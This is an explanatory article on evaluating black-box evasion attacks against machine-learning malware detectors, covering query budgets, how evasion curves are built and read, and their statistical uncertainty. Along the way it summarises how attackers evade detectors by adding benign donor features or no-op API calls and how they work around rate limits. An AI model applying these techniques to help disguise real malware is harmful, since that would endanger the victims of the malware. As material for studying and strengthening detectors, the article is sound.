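# Evasion rate as a function of query budget: measuring and reading attack success curves

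## Attackers who learn only from a classifier's answers

An evasion attack changes an input so that a machine-learning classifier puts it in the wrong class. The US standards institute NIST (2025) places such attacks at the deployment stage, after training, when the attacker can alter only the model's inputs. In malware detection, the attacker wants the detector to classify a malicious program as benign. Many attackers cannot inspect the detector. They can only submit a program, read the answer, change the program and submit it again. Each submission is one query. An evasion curve shows how the number of malicious programs that get through depends on the number of queries the attacker can make.

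A typical research detector begins by reducing a program to a feature vector, a fixed list of zeros and ones. Each position stands for something the program might contain, such as a permission, a software library, a network address or a call to a particular function of the operating system (an API call). A 1 means that the feature is present and a 0 that it is absent. These vectors are long: Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, used 58,975 features for DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, and 22,761 for SLEIPNIR, a collection of Windows programs. They write the detector as a function O, which returns 1 for malware and 0 for benign. The attacker starts from a vector X with O(X) = 1 and looks for a changed vector X′ such that

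O(X′) = 0 and check(X′) = check(X),

where check() stands for what the program does. The second condition requires the altered program to do the same harm as the original. Image attacks have no counterpart to it, and much of what is peculiar to malware evasion follows from it.

### What the attacker sees and knows

An attacker with score feedback receives the classifier's confidence as a number, while one with hard-label feedback receives only the predicted class. When a change to the input fails to flip the predicted class, the attacker can use the score to tell whether the change moved the input in the right direction, which a hard label does not reveal.

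An attacker who sees only a classifier's labels can need far more queries than one who also sees its scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tests both cases on an image classifier, using small pixel changes to try to make it assign each picture a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack with scores added random noise to the picture in many directions, recorded how the target class's score changed, and averaged the results to estimate the best direction in which to change the picture. It succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. The attack with only labels replaced the score with an estimate of how firmly the target class held, based on the labels returned for 50 randomly disturbed copies of the current picture. It succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries, more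 than 230 times as many.

Attackers also differ in what they know before they send any queries. A black-box attacker sees only the classifier's answers, although Rashid and Such let theirs know roughly what kind of features the detector extracts. Their gray-box attacker also has the training data and the feature statistics, but not the model. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. NIST classes this as a white-box attack, meaning one made with full knowledge of the system. The basic black-box attacker in Ilyas and colleagues receives class probabilities, while the one in Rashid and Such receives only labels, so two curves labelled "black-box" may describe attackers with very different information.

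In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the target, attacks the substitute with full access to its internals, and then tries the result on the real detector, hoping that the two share weaknesses. A black-box attacker needs queries to collect labelled examples for this training, while a gray-box attacker already has the training data and needs none. A query attack instead tests one altered program after another on the target itself. Against the SLEIPNIR detectors, Rashid and Such's black-box transfer attacks had an average evasion rate of 12.9%, compared with 69% for their black-box query attack. If anything, the 12.9% overstates the transfer attacks' success, because it is calculated only over examples that had already fooled the substitutes.

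### Why attacks on software borrow from benign programs

An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but can't change software features by such small amounts. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) gives the example of CreateFile(), a Windows API call that can't be turned into CreateFile() + 0.05. Because the feature is either present or absent, attack methods that follow a smooth gradient work poorly.

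Adding features to malware is safer than removing them, because removal may delete the code that does the harm. Rashid and Such allow both additions and removals on their Android datasets but only additions on SLEIPNIR, and they attribute the lower evasion rates on SLEIPNIR partly to this restriction.

The natural features to add to a malicious sample are donor features, which the attacker takes from benign samples. The detector has learned to associate these features with benign programs, so adding them moves the sample's feature vector towards the benign side. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes how to do this with real code, by cutting slices of bytecode from benign apps and inserting them into a malicious one. In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021) inject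 benign content that never executes, and argue that this takes fewer queries than injecting random bytes.

In Rashid and Such's version of the attack, the attacker changes a permitted feature, submits the new vector, and repeats until the detector classifies it as benign, the query budget runs out, or no permitted donor feature remains. The black-box attacker picks each feature at random. The gray-box attacker starts with the features that occur most often in benign samples, which raises the success rate and uses fewer queries.

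Published evasion rates often count altered programs that may no longer work. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reports that transplanting code between Android apps brings in large amounts of surrounding material and often makes the app impossible to rebuild. Many earlier evaluations checked little more than whether the altered app installed and started, which, according to the paper, considerably overstated the attacks' success. Other studies change only the vectors, without building a program. Rashid and Such call their own rules a lower bound on preserving function, and cite earlier research in which just over 60% of examples made this way ran as expected in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. An evasion rate computed on vectors may therefore include many programs that would no longer do anything malicious.

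### Attacks compared at a fixed number of queries

Ilyas and colleagues defined the query-limited setting as one in which the attacker must succeed within a budget of L queries. In their experiments, they set the limit high, at a million queries for the attack with scores, and measured how many queries each attack needed. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers*, Rosenberg, Elovici and colleagues (2018) instead fixed the budget at 100 or 200 queries and compared how many malicious programs evaded detection.

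The detectors classify the sequence of API calls that a program makes while it runs. The attack inserts extra calls without changing what the program does. These calls were either random or came from a generator trained to imitate benign sequences. The table gives the share of originally detected malware that evaded an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, when the attack started with many added calls and then reduced their number.

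| Feedback | Added calls | 100 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Benign-like | 84.77% | 97.53% |
| Label only | Benign-like | 82.21% | 87.96% |
| Score | Random | 69.28% | 79.71% |
| Label only | Random | 39.49% | 42.25% |

The top two rows show the paper's main results, 98% with scores and 88% without. In the bottom row, an attacker with only labels and random calls reaches 42.25%. Using benign-like calls would raise that to 87.96%, while access to the score would raise it to 79.71%. With benign-like calls, the score adds less than 3 percentage points at 100 queries but almost 10 at 200, because the attack with scores gains more from the second hundred queries.

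This penalty is much smaller than the one Ilyas and colleagues found on images, and the tasks explain at least part of the difference. The image attack had to reach one particular class among many while keeping every pixel within a narrow range of its original value. The malware attacker only has to switch between two classes, and in these experiments could increase the number of calls by up to 50%. Demetrio and colleagues similarly observe that, even without scores, random exploration usually finds a version of a Windows file that evades detection if the attacker injects enough benign content.

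Rosenberg and colleagues also compare their method with an earlier attack from their group, which trains a substitute model. The earlier attack evaded the same network 99.99% of the time, but it used about 2,258 queries, while the label-only attack averaged 143. A single substitute can serve for many malicious programs, which reduces the number of queries per program. But Rosenberg and colleagues argue that an attacker usually has just one program to disguise, and that a service that blocks heavy users responds to the total number of queries.

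### Why queries are scarce

Price is the simplest reason. Ilyas and colleagues cite Clarifai's detector of indecent images, which cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, or about $2,400 for an attack of a million queries. At that rate, their label-only attack would cost roughly $6,500 for a typical picture. But two hundred queries would cost less than fifty cents, so price alone does little to stop the malware attacks that Rosenberg and colleagues describe.

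Rate limits slow the attacker down. VirusTotal is an online service that checks submitted files with dozens of security products. According to VirusTotal's *Public vs Premium API*, the free interface accepts 4 requests a minute and 500 a day, and users may not register several accounts to get around these limits. Paying customers have the rate set by their licence. At the free rate, 200 queries take 50 minutes, 2,258 queries run into a fifth day, and 2.7 million take nearly fifteen years.

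The attacker also risks being noticed. Rosenberg and colleagues note that many queries from one computer may look like an attack, and the service may then stop answering. The attacker could spread the queries over a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, but that costs far more. For an attack that needs only a few hundred queries, the risk of being noticed probably matters more than the price of the queries. The size of the risk depends on what the defender does with incoming queries.

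A stateless defence judges each query separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. A stateful defence stores past queries and checks them for signs of an attack, such as a run of programs that differ in only a few features. A moving target defence changes which model answers, over time or from query to query, so that what the attacker learned from earlier answers may no longer hold.

### One point on an evasion curve

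Ilyas and colleagues write the query limit as L, Demetrio and colleagues as T, and Rashid and Such as n_max, the largest number of queries that an attack may make for one malicious input. An evasion curve plots the evasion rate against this budget. The evasion rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier has accepted as benign within that many queries. Rashid and Such draw one curve for each defence they test, using about 230 malicious programs from each collection. Each row in Rosenberg and colleagues' results gives two points on another curve.

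Suppose a detector's curve passes through 60% at 50 queries, and the evaluators attacked 230 programs. Then 138 of the programs had received a "benign" answer within 50 queries, and the other 92 had not. Some of the 138 may have needed two queries and others forty-nine. The part of the curve to the left of 50 queries shows when they got through.

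## What counts as an evasion and what counts as a query

A few of the 230 programs in that example might have passed as benign before the attacker changed anything, because detectors miss some malware even without an attack. Evaluators have to decide whether to count those misses as evasions, what other conditions a passing program must meet to qualify, and which submissions use up part of the attacker's query budget. Two groups that decide differently can get different curves from the same attack on the same detector.

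### Programs that the detector had already missed

*Android HIV* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) divides the number of malicious apps that the detector labels benign by all 1,000 malicious apps in the test set. The main target is MaMaDroid, a detector that groups an app's API calls and uses the transition probabilities between groups as features. With its coarser grouping, MaMaDroid missed between 4% and 11% of the malware before any attack, depending on the classifier. If the horizontal axis counts altered versions of a program, these misses put the curve above zero at n = 0.

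Evaluators can instead leave the missed programs out, as Rosenberg and colleagues did when they counted only malware that their detector had originally caught. To convert one rate into the other, let b be the share missed before the attack and r the evasion rate over all malware. If every program missed at the start still passes at the end, then

evasion rate over detected malware = (r − b) / (1 − b).

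The table applies this to one of Chen and colleagues' attacks. The attacker knew which features MaMaDroid uses but could not see its training data or outputs, and worked out the changes on a substitute network trained on other apps.

| Classifier in MaMaDroid | Missed before the attack | Evasion rate, all malware | Evasion rate, detected malware (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 56% | 54% |
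| Support vector machine | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| 1 nearest neighbour | 8% | 15% | 8% |
| 3 nearest neighbours | 11% | 14% | 3% |

The choice of denominator hardly matters for the random forest, but for the classifier with three nearest neighbours, 11 of the 14 percentage points were already there before the attack began. The denominator therefore matters most for weak attacks and for the left end of any curve, where the attacker has made few queries.

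Leaving out the missed programs makes it harder to compare several detectors, because each detector misses different programs. A poor detector would be tested only on the malware that it recognises easily. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers, avoid this in their own experiments by choosing 100 images that all their target models classify correctly. Every curve then starts at zero and describes the same images, but the set excludes any image that even one model misclassified.

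A curve that starts at zero can still rise sharply at the first query. In Suya and colleagues' tests, Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, which adds random noise. The attacker had not yet received any answer from the classifier, so these successes came from images that were easy to attack.

In their study of moving target defences, Rashid and Such define the evasion rate only in the way mentioned earlier, dividing by the number of altered programs that fooled the substitutes. For a transfer attack, this measures how well success on the substitutes carries over to the real detector. But the rate also depends on how cautious the attacker is. In their strongest transfer attack, the attacker submits only altered programs that fool at least three of four substitutes, and the rate leaves out the rest. Suppose the attacker starts with 230 programs, 40 pass this test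 and 30 of those evade the target. The evasion rate is 75% by this definition and 13% over all the programs. A stricter test could raise the first figure even if fewer malicious programs evaded the target.

A query attack uses no substitutes, so the definition gives it no denominator. The natural choice is the number of malicious programs attacked, but this still requires a rule for programs that the detector misses from the start. The query attack in Rashid and Such's *MalProtect* counts each of these as a success with no changes made. If the evaluators ran that procedure on every malicious program in the test set, their curves include the detector's ordinary misses.

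### The test programs and the permitted changes

The two studies by Rashid and Such use the same malicious programs for testing: 229 from DREBIN, 230 from SLEIPNIR and 234 from AndroZoo, all held back from the detectors' training data. AndroZoo is a collection of Android apps. The researchers use apps from 2017 and 2018 and represent them with 10,000 features. They label an app malicious if at least four of VirusTotal's security products flag it and benign if none do, and discard the rest. Their AndroZoo curves therefore describe malware that several products already recognise. With test sets of this size, one program moves a curve by about 0.4 percentage points.

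The permitted changes depend on the collection. Rashid and Such divide the Android features into eight families. The attacker may add but not remove hardware requirements, requested permissions and intents (messages through which apps start one another's components). The attacker may add or remove app components, network addresses and two families of API calls, but may not change the eighth family, the permissions that the code actually uses. On SLEIPNIR, the attacker may only add features, because of the way its makers extracted them from the Windows files. If an attack makes a forbidden change, the evaluators reverse it before they submit the vector.

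This check examines only the kind of feature that changed, not a working program. To remove an API call safely, the attacker would have to encrypt the call or rewrite the code around it to keep the program's behavior the same. In the vector, the removal only changes a 1 to a 0, whether or not anyone could carry it out. A vector that passes may still describe a broken program, so the check gives only a lower bound on preserved function. If the sandbox figure of just over 60% held for the programs that evaded, an evasion rate of 60% on vectors would correspond to roughly 36% for programs that still worked.

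Chen and colleagues set a higher standard. They inserted the extra calls into the app's code, rebuilt the app, and counted a success only if MaMaDroid labelled the rebuilt app benign. They also confirmed that every modified app installed and launched on a phone. They didn't verify that the malicious part still worked, which they found difficult to do, but presumed that it did because the calls they added do nothing.

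Their results also show that the evasion rate depends heavily on which changes an evaluation permits. In the simpler version of the attack, they invented packages whose names begin like those of Android system packages, so MaMaDroid grouped calls to them with real system calls. A filter that recognises only genuine system packages would remove most of these added calls. To get round such a filter, Chen and colleagues used only real system calls with no useful effect, such as writing an empty message to a log. The evasion rate fell from 99% to 59%, and evading the random forest now took about 2,000 added calls per app.

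### Evading programs and evading queries

In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such report that their black-box attack peaked at an evasion rate of about 50% against veto voting, in which a group of models answers "malware" if any one of them does. (They later give the same peak as about 40%.) They conclude that around "one in two to three queries" can still evade this defence. That would be a fair description of the programs, but not of the queries.

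A run stops at the first "benign" answer, so it contains at most one evading query. Suppose an attacker tries 230 programs with a budget of 100 queries each. Half of the programs evade the detector, taking 20 queries on average, and the other half use all 100. The successful runs take 2,300 queries and the failed ones 11,500, so 115 of the 13,800 queries evade the detector, or one in 120.

The share of queries that evade is the evasion rate divided by the average number of queries per program, which here is 0.5 / 60, or one query in 120. An evasion rate of 50% means that one query in two evades only if the attacker sends one query per program.

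The two rates can also move in opposite directions. If the attacker in the example doubles the cap to 200 and no further program evades detection, the evasion rate stays at 50%, but the failed runs now take 23,000 queries and only one query in 220 evades. An attacker with a single program to disguise cares about the 50%, but one who pays by the query now pays for 220 queries per evasion, up from 120.

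### One success or a reliable one

An ordinary detector always returns the same output for the same input, so a program that evades it once will evade it again. A moving target defence may return a different output the second time, so Rashid and Such submit each successful program 100 times and record how often it evades detection. They call this the repeat evasion rate.

In the black-box query attack, the rate at which programs that had evaded once did so again was 100% for every defence except StratDef, which chooses among several varied models each time it makes a prediction. Against StratDef, it averaged 53.9% on SLEIPNIR and 53.5% on AndroZoo, but 100% on DREBIN. If 60% of programs evade such a defence within the budget and each has a 54% chance of evading it again, only about 32% of all programs would get through on their next submission, which is the one that matters to an attacker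 who has finished testing and sends the program to a victim.

StratDef is much steadier on ordinary inputs. Its answers to the same test inputs varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR. The contrast on SLEIPNIR probably arises because the attack stops as soon as it receives one "benign" answer. Against a defence with several models, this will often happen while some of them still reject the program.

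Even a repeat evasion rate of 100% may be weak evidence that a program will still evade after the defence changes its models. Morphence, another moving target defence, keeps the same models until it has received a set number of queries, then generates new ones. When Rashid and Such sent one unchanged input to Morphence thousands of times, the answer varied only between about queries 3,000 and 5,000 and again between 7,000 and 8,000. A test with 100 resubmissions can easily finish before the models change.

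Random answers affect the curve itself as well. Suppose that each submission of a malicious program has a probability p of receiving a "benign" answer by chance, independently of the others. The probability of at least one such answer in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 2%, this comes to 18% after 10 queries, 64% after 50, 87% after 100 and 98% after 200. An attacker who kept submitting the same unaltered file would produce a steadily rising evasion curve. The repeat evasion rate would show that these evasions were due to chance, because a program that got through this way would evade only about twice in its next 100 submissions. Evaluators could also submit each unaltered program as many times as the budget allows and plot the result beside the attack's curve.

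StratDef's 54% is far too high for luck of this kind to explain most of the successes. But if each successful program had the same 54% chance of evading on every attempt, only about 2% of them would pass a stricter rule that required at least nine evasions in ten attempts. An attacker who wanted that assurance would also have to make ten more queries for every candidate.

### Which submissions to count

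Even for a single program, the number of queries depends on how the evaluators write the attack. The version in *MalProtect* is a loop that starts with the unaltered program and a counter at zero. Each round begins by submitting the current version to the detector. If the detector returns "malware" and the counter is below n_max, the loop adds donor features, undoes any forbidden changes and raises the counter by one. After the loop ends, a final line submits the current version once more to determine whether the attack succeeded.

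A run with n_max = 10 that reaches the cap without succeeding submits the unaltered program and then ten altered ones, for a total of eleven inputs. The final line submits the last input again, which brings the total to twelve calls to the detector. As written, the procedure therefore submits n_max + 1 distinct inputs and makes n_max + 2 calls. An implementer would probably store the last answer and skip the final call, and Rashid and Such may well have done so. The two extra calls are negligible at a cap of 500, but at a cap of 10 they add 20% to the budget, which matters because some stateful defences react within the first few queries.

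Against a defence with random answers, the final call could also change the result. A program just labelled benign would need a second benign label to count as a success, and with a repeat evasion rate of 54% it would fail 46% of the time. A program still labelled malware at the cap would get one extra chance to evade.

Evaluators can choose whether to count the submission of the original, unaltered program as a query. An attacker who assumes that the detector already flags the program can skip this submission. Counting it shifts the whole curve one query to the right, so programs that the detector missed from the start appear at one query instead of zero. The shift matters little in a long attack, but curves that follow different conventions don't line up over the first few queries.

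The number of queries does not show how much the attacker changed the program. In the *MalProtect* version of the attack, each round adds one donor feature and then a random number of others, which can be up to the whole donor list. A program may differ from the original in thousands of features after a few queries. An attack that added one feature at a time would need many more queries to make the same changes.

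Chen and colleagues count the changes made to each app instead of the queries. One of their attacks added an average of 35 API calls per app when MaMaDroid used its coarser grouping and 814 when it used the finer one. In two of their four scenarios, the attacker also queried the real detector to learn when to stop making changes. Against the support vector machine, this raised the evasion rate of the attack in the table above from 10% to 99%. They don't report how many queries this took, so the 99% can't be placed on an evasion curve.

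### Queries spent in advance and work done locally

A black-box transfer attack spends most of its queries before it submits any altered program. For their main experiments, Rashid and Such labelled the substitutes' training data with 1,423 queries on DREBIN, 1,513 on SLEIPNIR and 1,494 on AndroZoo. If an attacker spends S queries on the substitutes, uses them for m programs and then sends q queries for each program, the average cost per program is

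S / m + q.

The training takes 1,513 queries, which is fewer than 7 per program when spread over the 230 SLEIPNIR programs, but an attacker with one program still needs all of them. If a query attack needs 100 queries per program, the transfer attack uses fewer queries in total only once the attacker has about 16 programs to disguise, even if every one gets through on its first submission. Rashid and Such also find that 100 or fewer training inputs can be enough for a high evasion rate, which would lower the threshold to two programs.

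Query attacks can also reuse what the attacker learned from earlier programs. If a set of donor features worked for one program, the attacker can try it first on the next. The number of queries spent on the second program then depends on the results from the first, and a per-program budget understates what the attacker knew at the start. Rashid and Such test a related idea, applying exactly the same set of changes to several programs. This can save queries, but it evaded the detectors much less often than choosing changes for each program separately.

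Query counts can be far larger when attackers first copy the target model or reconstruct its training data and then use the result in every later attack, as Suya and colleagues discuss. They cite a copying method that needs at least 4 million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The attacker would have to attack 40,000 images to bring the average down to 100 queries per image.

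Other preparation uses no queries. Suya and colleagues gave an attacker four ready-made models similar to the target. The attacker used these models to alter images, submitted the images to the target, and ran Square Attack only on those that failed. Square Attack alone took an average of 2,317 queries and the combination took 117, both with a 100% success rate. Anyone who compared the two curves without knowing about the ready-made models would credit the whole improvement to a better search.

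The combined attack replaces queries with computation on the attacker's own machine, and an evasion curve doesn't measure that computation. Suya and colleagues show that accounting for it can reverse the ranking of two attacks. They compared BayesOpt and RayS, which both use only the labels the model returns. BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model of the answers so far, while RayS uses a simpler, faster search. BayesOpt succeeded more often at low numbers of queries. But RayS was well ahead when they plotted success against running time, because BayesOpt's calculations become slower and use more memory with each answer added.

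Suya and colleagues recommend reporting running time alongside queries, since some attackers care more about one than the other. For example, an attacker who holds a copy of the model in sealed hardware can query it freely and is limited only by computing time. Their evidence comes from images, and they warn that the rankings may not carry over to malware. Choosing donor features at random takes almost no computing. Most of a malware attacker's local work is rebuilding each altered program and checking that it still runs, and an evaluation on feature vectors skips both steps.

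## Building the curve from attack logs

To draw an evasion curve, evaluators need one number for each malicious program: how many queries the attack had made when the detector first classified a version of the program as benign. Call this number Tᵢ for program i. With N programs, the evasion rate at n queries is

F(n) = (number of programs with Tᵢ ≤ n) / N.

If a run reaches the cap without success, evaluators know only that Tᵢ is larger than the cap. Statisticians call this a censored run. The program still counts in N, so it lowers the curve at every budget, as it would if Tᵢ were infinite.

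Suppose an attacker tries ten programs with a cap of 100 queries per program. Eight of them evade the detector, after 1, 2, 2, 4, 7, 15, 40 and 90 queries. The detector still flags the other two after 100 queries.

| Queries allowed (n) | Programs that have evaded | Evasion rate F(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 50 | 7 | 70% |
| 100 | 8 | 80% |

F(n) cannot fall as n grows, because a program that evades within 50 queries has also evaded within 51. This holds even if a moving target defence flags the same program again on its next submission, since F counts only the first evasion. A published curve that dips must therefore have been calculated differently.

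The curve rises in steps. In the example, it stays at 70% from 40 queries to 89 and jumps to 80% at 90. Plotting only the four points in the table and joining them with straight lines would give 75% at 75 queries, when the true figure is 70%. With the full log, evaluators can compute the rate at any budget up to the cap. They can also find the budget needed to reach a given rate. In the example, an attacker needs a budget of 7 queries per program to get half the programs through and 90 to get 80% through.

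The formula works only if every failed run reached the cap. Suppose one of the two failed runs in the example had crashed after 60 queries. The curve up to 60 queries would not change, but the rate at 100 could be 80% or 90%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for censored data, would give 85%, because it assumes that the interrupted program had the same chance of evading later as the two programs still running, one of which did evade. This assumption is reasonable for a crash, but not if the evaluators gave up on programs that looked hopeless. If a run ends because the attack has no permitted donor feature left to add, more queries would not help, so Tᵢ is infinite.

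### Run-time distributions and data profiles

Researchers who compare optimisation algorithms have a similar problem. Many of these algorithms try to minimise a function by evaluating it at one point after another, and each evaluation may require a simulation that takes a lot of computation. An evaluation corresponds to a query, and a solved problem to an evasion.

Moré and Wild (2008), in *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, proposed plotting the share of test problems that an algorithm solves against the number of evaluations it may use. They called the result a data profile:

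d(α) = (number of problems with tₚ / (nₚ + 1) ≤ α) / (number of problems).

Here tₚ is the number of evaluations the algorithm needs to solve problem p, or infinity if it doesn't solve it within the limit, and nₚ is the number of variables in p. Without the division by nₚ + 1, this is the same formula as F(n). Moré and Wild divide because problems with more variables usually take more evaluations. Malware evaluators have less reason to divide, since a single query can add thousands of features at once.

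Moré and Wild count an optimisation problem as solved when an algorithm achieves a chosen share of the largest improvement found by any of the compared algorithms. Adding a better algorithm to the comparison can therefore lower the curves of the others. Evasion curves don't have this problem, because an attack succeeds when the detector classifies the sample as benign, regardless of how well other attacks do.

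Data profiles are still in use, and OptiProfiler, a benchmarking platform by Huang, Ragonneau and Zhang (2026), supports them. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) gives a reason to look at the whole curve, since people who run a benchmark often don't know what budget later users will have. Similarly, people who evaluate a detector don't know how many queries an attacker can make.

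An older version of the curve, the run-length distribution, describes a single problem. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013; first published in 1998) runs a randomised algorithm many times on one problem with a very high cutoff, then plots the share of runs that have succeeded within n steps. Evasion curves usually come from one run on each of many programs, so they reflect both chance in the search and differences between the programs. The paper warns that averaging over unlike problems can produce a curve whose shape fits none of them.

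COCO, a widely used platform for comparing optimisation algorithms, also plots the share of problems solved within each budget. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) explain in *COCO* that failed runs count in the denominator. But the platform also simulates restarts. When a run fails, the software draws another at random until it gets a successful one, then adds up the evaluations from all the runs it used. Applied to the ten programs above, it might draw a failed run of 100 queries and then the run that succeeded after 7, and record a success at 107. With enough restarts, the curve would reach 100%.

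Hansen and colleagues can simulate restarts because they treat runs on shifted versions of the same function as repetitions of one problem. Malicious programs are not interchangeable in this way, because succeeding with one program doesn't get a different one through. To simulate restarts for malware, evaluators would need several runs on the same program, each with different random choices.

### One long run or a separate run for each budget

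Evaluators who want the evasion rate at 10, 50 and 100 queries can run the attack once on each program with a cap of 100 queries and read all three rates from the log. They can also run a separate attack for each budget, but this takes up to 160 queries per program instead of up to 100.

Truncating the log of a long run gives the correct result for a smaller query budget if the cap doesn't affect what the attack does before reaching it. The donor-feature attack in Rashid and Such's *MalProtect* meets this condition because its cap determines only when the loop stops, not which features the attack adds. The first 50 queries of a 500-query run are therefore the same queries an attacker with a budget of 50 would have sent.

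If each query budget is tested in a separate run, the measured evasion rate can fall as the budget grows. Because the attack picks features at random, a program that evaded after 40 queries in a run capped at 50 may fail to evade in a new run capped at 100. If each of 230 programs has a 60% chance of evading within 50 queries and a 62% chance within 100, and the runs are independent, the measured rate at 100 will be below the rate at 50 about one time in three.

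Evaluators can prevent these dips by using the same random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, at every budget. This only works if the defence also gives the same answers each time. If the attack also behaves the same way whatever its cap, each short run repeats the beginning of the long one, so the separate runs add no information.

An attack whose strategy depends on its query budget needs a separate run for each budget. It might reserve its last 20 queries for a final refinement, or make large changes early and small ones later. Such an attack may have barely started after 50 queries of a run planned for 1,000, so its success rate at that point probably understates what it could achieve with a budget of 50. This makes the defence look safer than it is against attackers with few queries.

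Tušar, Hansen and Brockhoff (2017), in *Anytime Benchmarking of Budget-Dependent Algorithms with the COCO Platform*, demonstrate the effect with differential evolution, an algorithm that improves a population of candidate solutions. They set the population size according to the budget. For a ten-variable problem, the population had 12 members with a budget of 100 evaluations, 27 with 1,000 and 48 with 10,000. The versions with smaller budgets generally improved faster at the start, so the early part of the longest run understated what the algorithm could do with a small budget.

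Some optimisers choose their methods according to the budget. *Adaptive Multi Mode* (2026) describes one that, on problems with two or three variables, gives the whole budget to a single method if it has at most ten evaluations per variable. It tests for certain kinds of structure only when it has at least 100 evaluations per variable. A long run that begins with such tests is a poor guide to how the optimiser would use a short one.

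Tušar and colleagues build a full curve for an algorithm like this by running it at a series of increasing budgets and joining the results. With budgets of 50 and 100, the first 50 evaluations of the curve come from the shorter run, and evaluations 51 to 100 come from the longer one. Running every budget from 1 to 1,000 would take 500,500 evaluations per problem. Spacing the budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale, with ten for each factor of ten, reduces this to about 4,859.

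The joined curve is harder to interpret for attacks. Suppose a program evades in the run capped at 50 queries but not in the run capped at 100. On the joined curve, it counts as evaded at 100 queries, although the evaluators used 150 across the two runs and the attack planned for 100 failed. Plotting the final result of each run as a separate point is safer and leaves any dips visible.

### Square Attack's step schedule

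Square Attack, the image attack that Suya and colleagues used in their tests, does adjust to its query budget. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes how, at each step, the attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if the classifier's scores move away from the correct class. The squares start large, and in a run of 10,000 steps, the share of the image that each one covers halves at steps 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. For any other number of steps, the attack rescales this schedule.

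If the rescaling is proportional, a 1,000-step run makes the same eight halvings at steps 1, 5, 20, 100, 200, 400, 600 and 800. By step 150, it has halved the squares four times, from 5% of the picture to about 0.3%, while the 10,000-step run has halved them twice, to 1.25%. The success rate at 1,000 queries in a log capped at 10,000 therefore describes a different attack from the one that a user with 1,000 queries would run.

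The error from cutting a run short may be small on an undefended model. Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the starting size of the squares from 1.25% to 40% of the picture on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. At every setting, the attack succeeded on every image within 10,000 queries, using fewer than 140 on average, compared with 73 at the setting they chose. The size of the squares affected only how quickly the attack succeeded, so the error would mostly affect the left part of the curve.

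The main results use 1,000 ImageNet images and a cap of 10,000 queries. The attack received the classifier's scores and succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong class. In the table, a "per pixel" limit is on how much each pixel may change, and an "overall" limit is on the combined size of the changes.

| Classifier | Limit on changes | Success within 10,000 queries | Half of the successes came within |
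|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Per pixel | 99.7% | 24 queries |
| ResNet-50 | Per pixel | 100% | 11 queries |
| VGG-16-BN | Per pixel | 100% | 1 query |
| Inception v3 | Overall | 92.9% | 385 queries |
| ResNet-50 | Overall | 99.3% | 170 queries |
| VGG-16-BN | Overall | 99.2% | 109 queries |

Each row gives two points on a curve. On Inception v3 with the overall limit, for example, the attack had succeeded on about 46% of the images by 385 queries and on 92.9% by 10,000. On VGG-16-BN with the per-pixel limit, the attack succeeded on at least half of the images with its first query, which adds random vertical stripes. These were record results in 2019, but newer attacks have since surpassed them. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and ranked a method called MCG first among those that use scores.

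### How much of a curve could be chance

The malicious programs in an evaluation are a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a somewhat different curve. If 18% of 230 programs evade at some budget, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from about 13.6% to 23.5%. For the ten programs in the worked example, the interval for the 80% evasion rate at the cap runs from 49% to 94%.

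These intervals apply to a single budget that the evaluators chose in advance. Someone who looks along the whole curve for its most striking point needs a wider margin, because the largest chance deviation could be anywhere. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one. The probability that the measured curve differs from the true one by more than ε at any budget is at most

2 exp(−2Nε²).

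Setting this to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2N)), which is about 0.09 for 230 programs. The band extends 9 percentage points above and below the whole curve, so where the measured rate is 18%, the true rate could be from 9% to 27%. Evaluators would need 738 programs to narrow the band to 5 points on either side.

A result of zero is also uncertain. If the true evasion rate were 1.3%, there would be a 5% chance that none of the 230 programs evaded. The evaluators can therefore rule out rates above about 1.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Among 10,000 malicious programs, a rate of 1.3% would mean 130 evasions.

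A large difference between two success rates can be weak evidence when the samples are small. Hansen and colleagues point out that 4 successes in 15 runs are not significantly different from 0 in 15 at the 5% level. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.10, so if the true success rates were equal, a difference at least this large would still occur about 10% of the time. An evaluator who tested two defences on 15 programs each and measured evasion rates of 27% and 0% would therefore not have good evidence that one defence was better.

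### Comparing two curves from the same programs

Evaluators usually test every defence on the same programs, which lets them detect smaller differences. Suppose that, within 100 queries, 41 of 230 programs evade defence A and 55 evade defence B. The rates are 18% and 24%, and their Wilson intervals overlap. A test that treats the results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.11.

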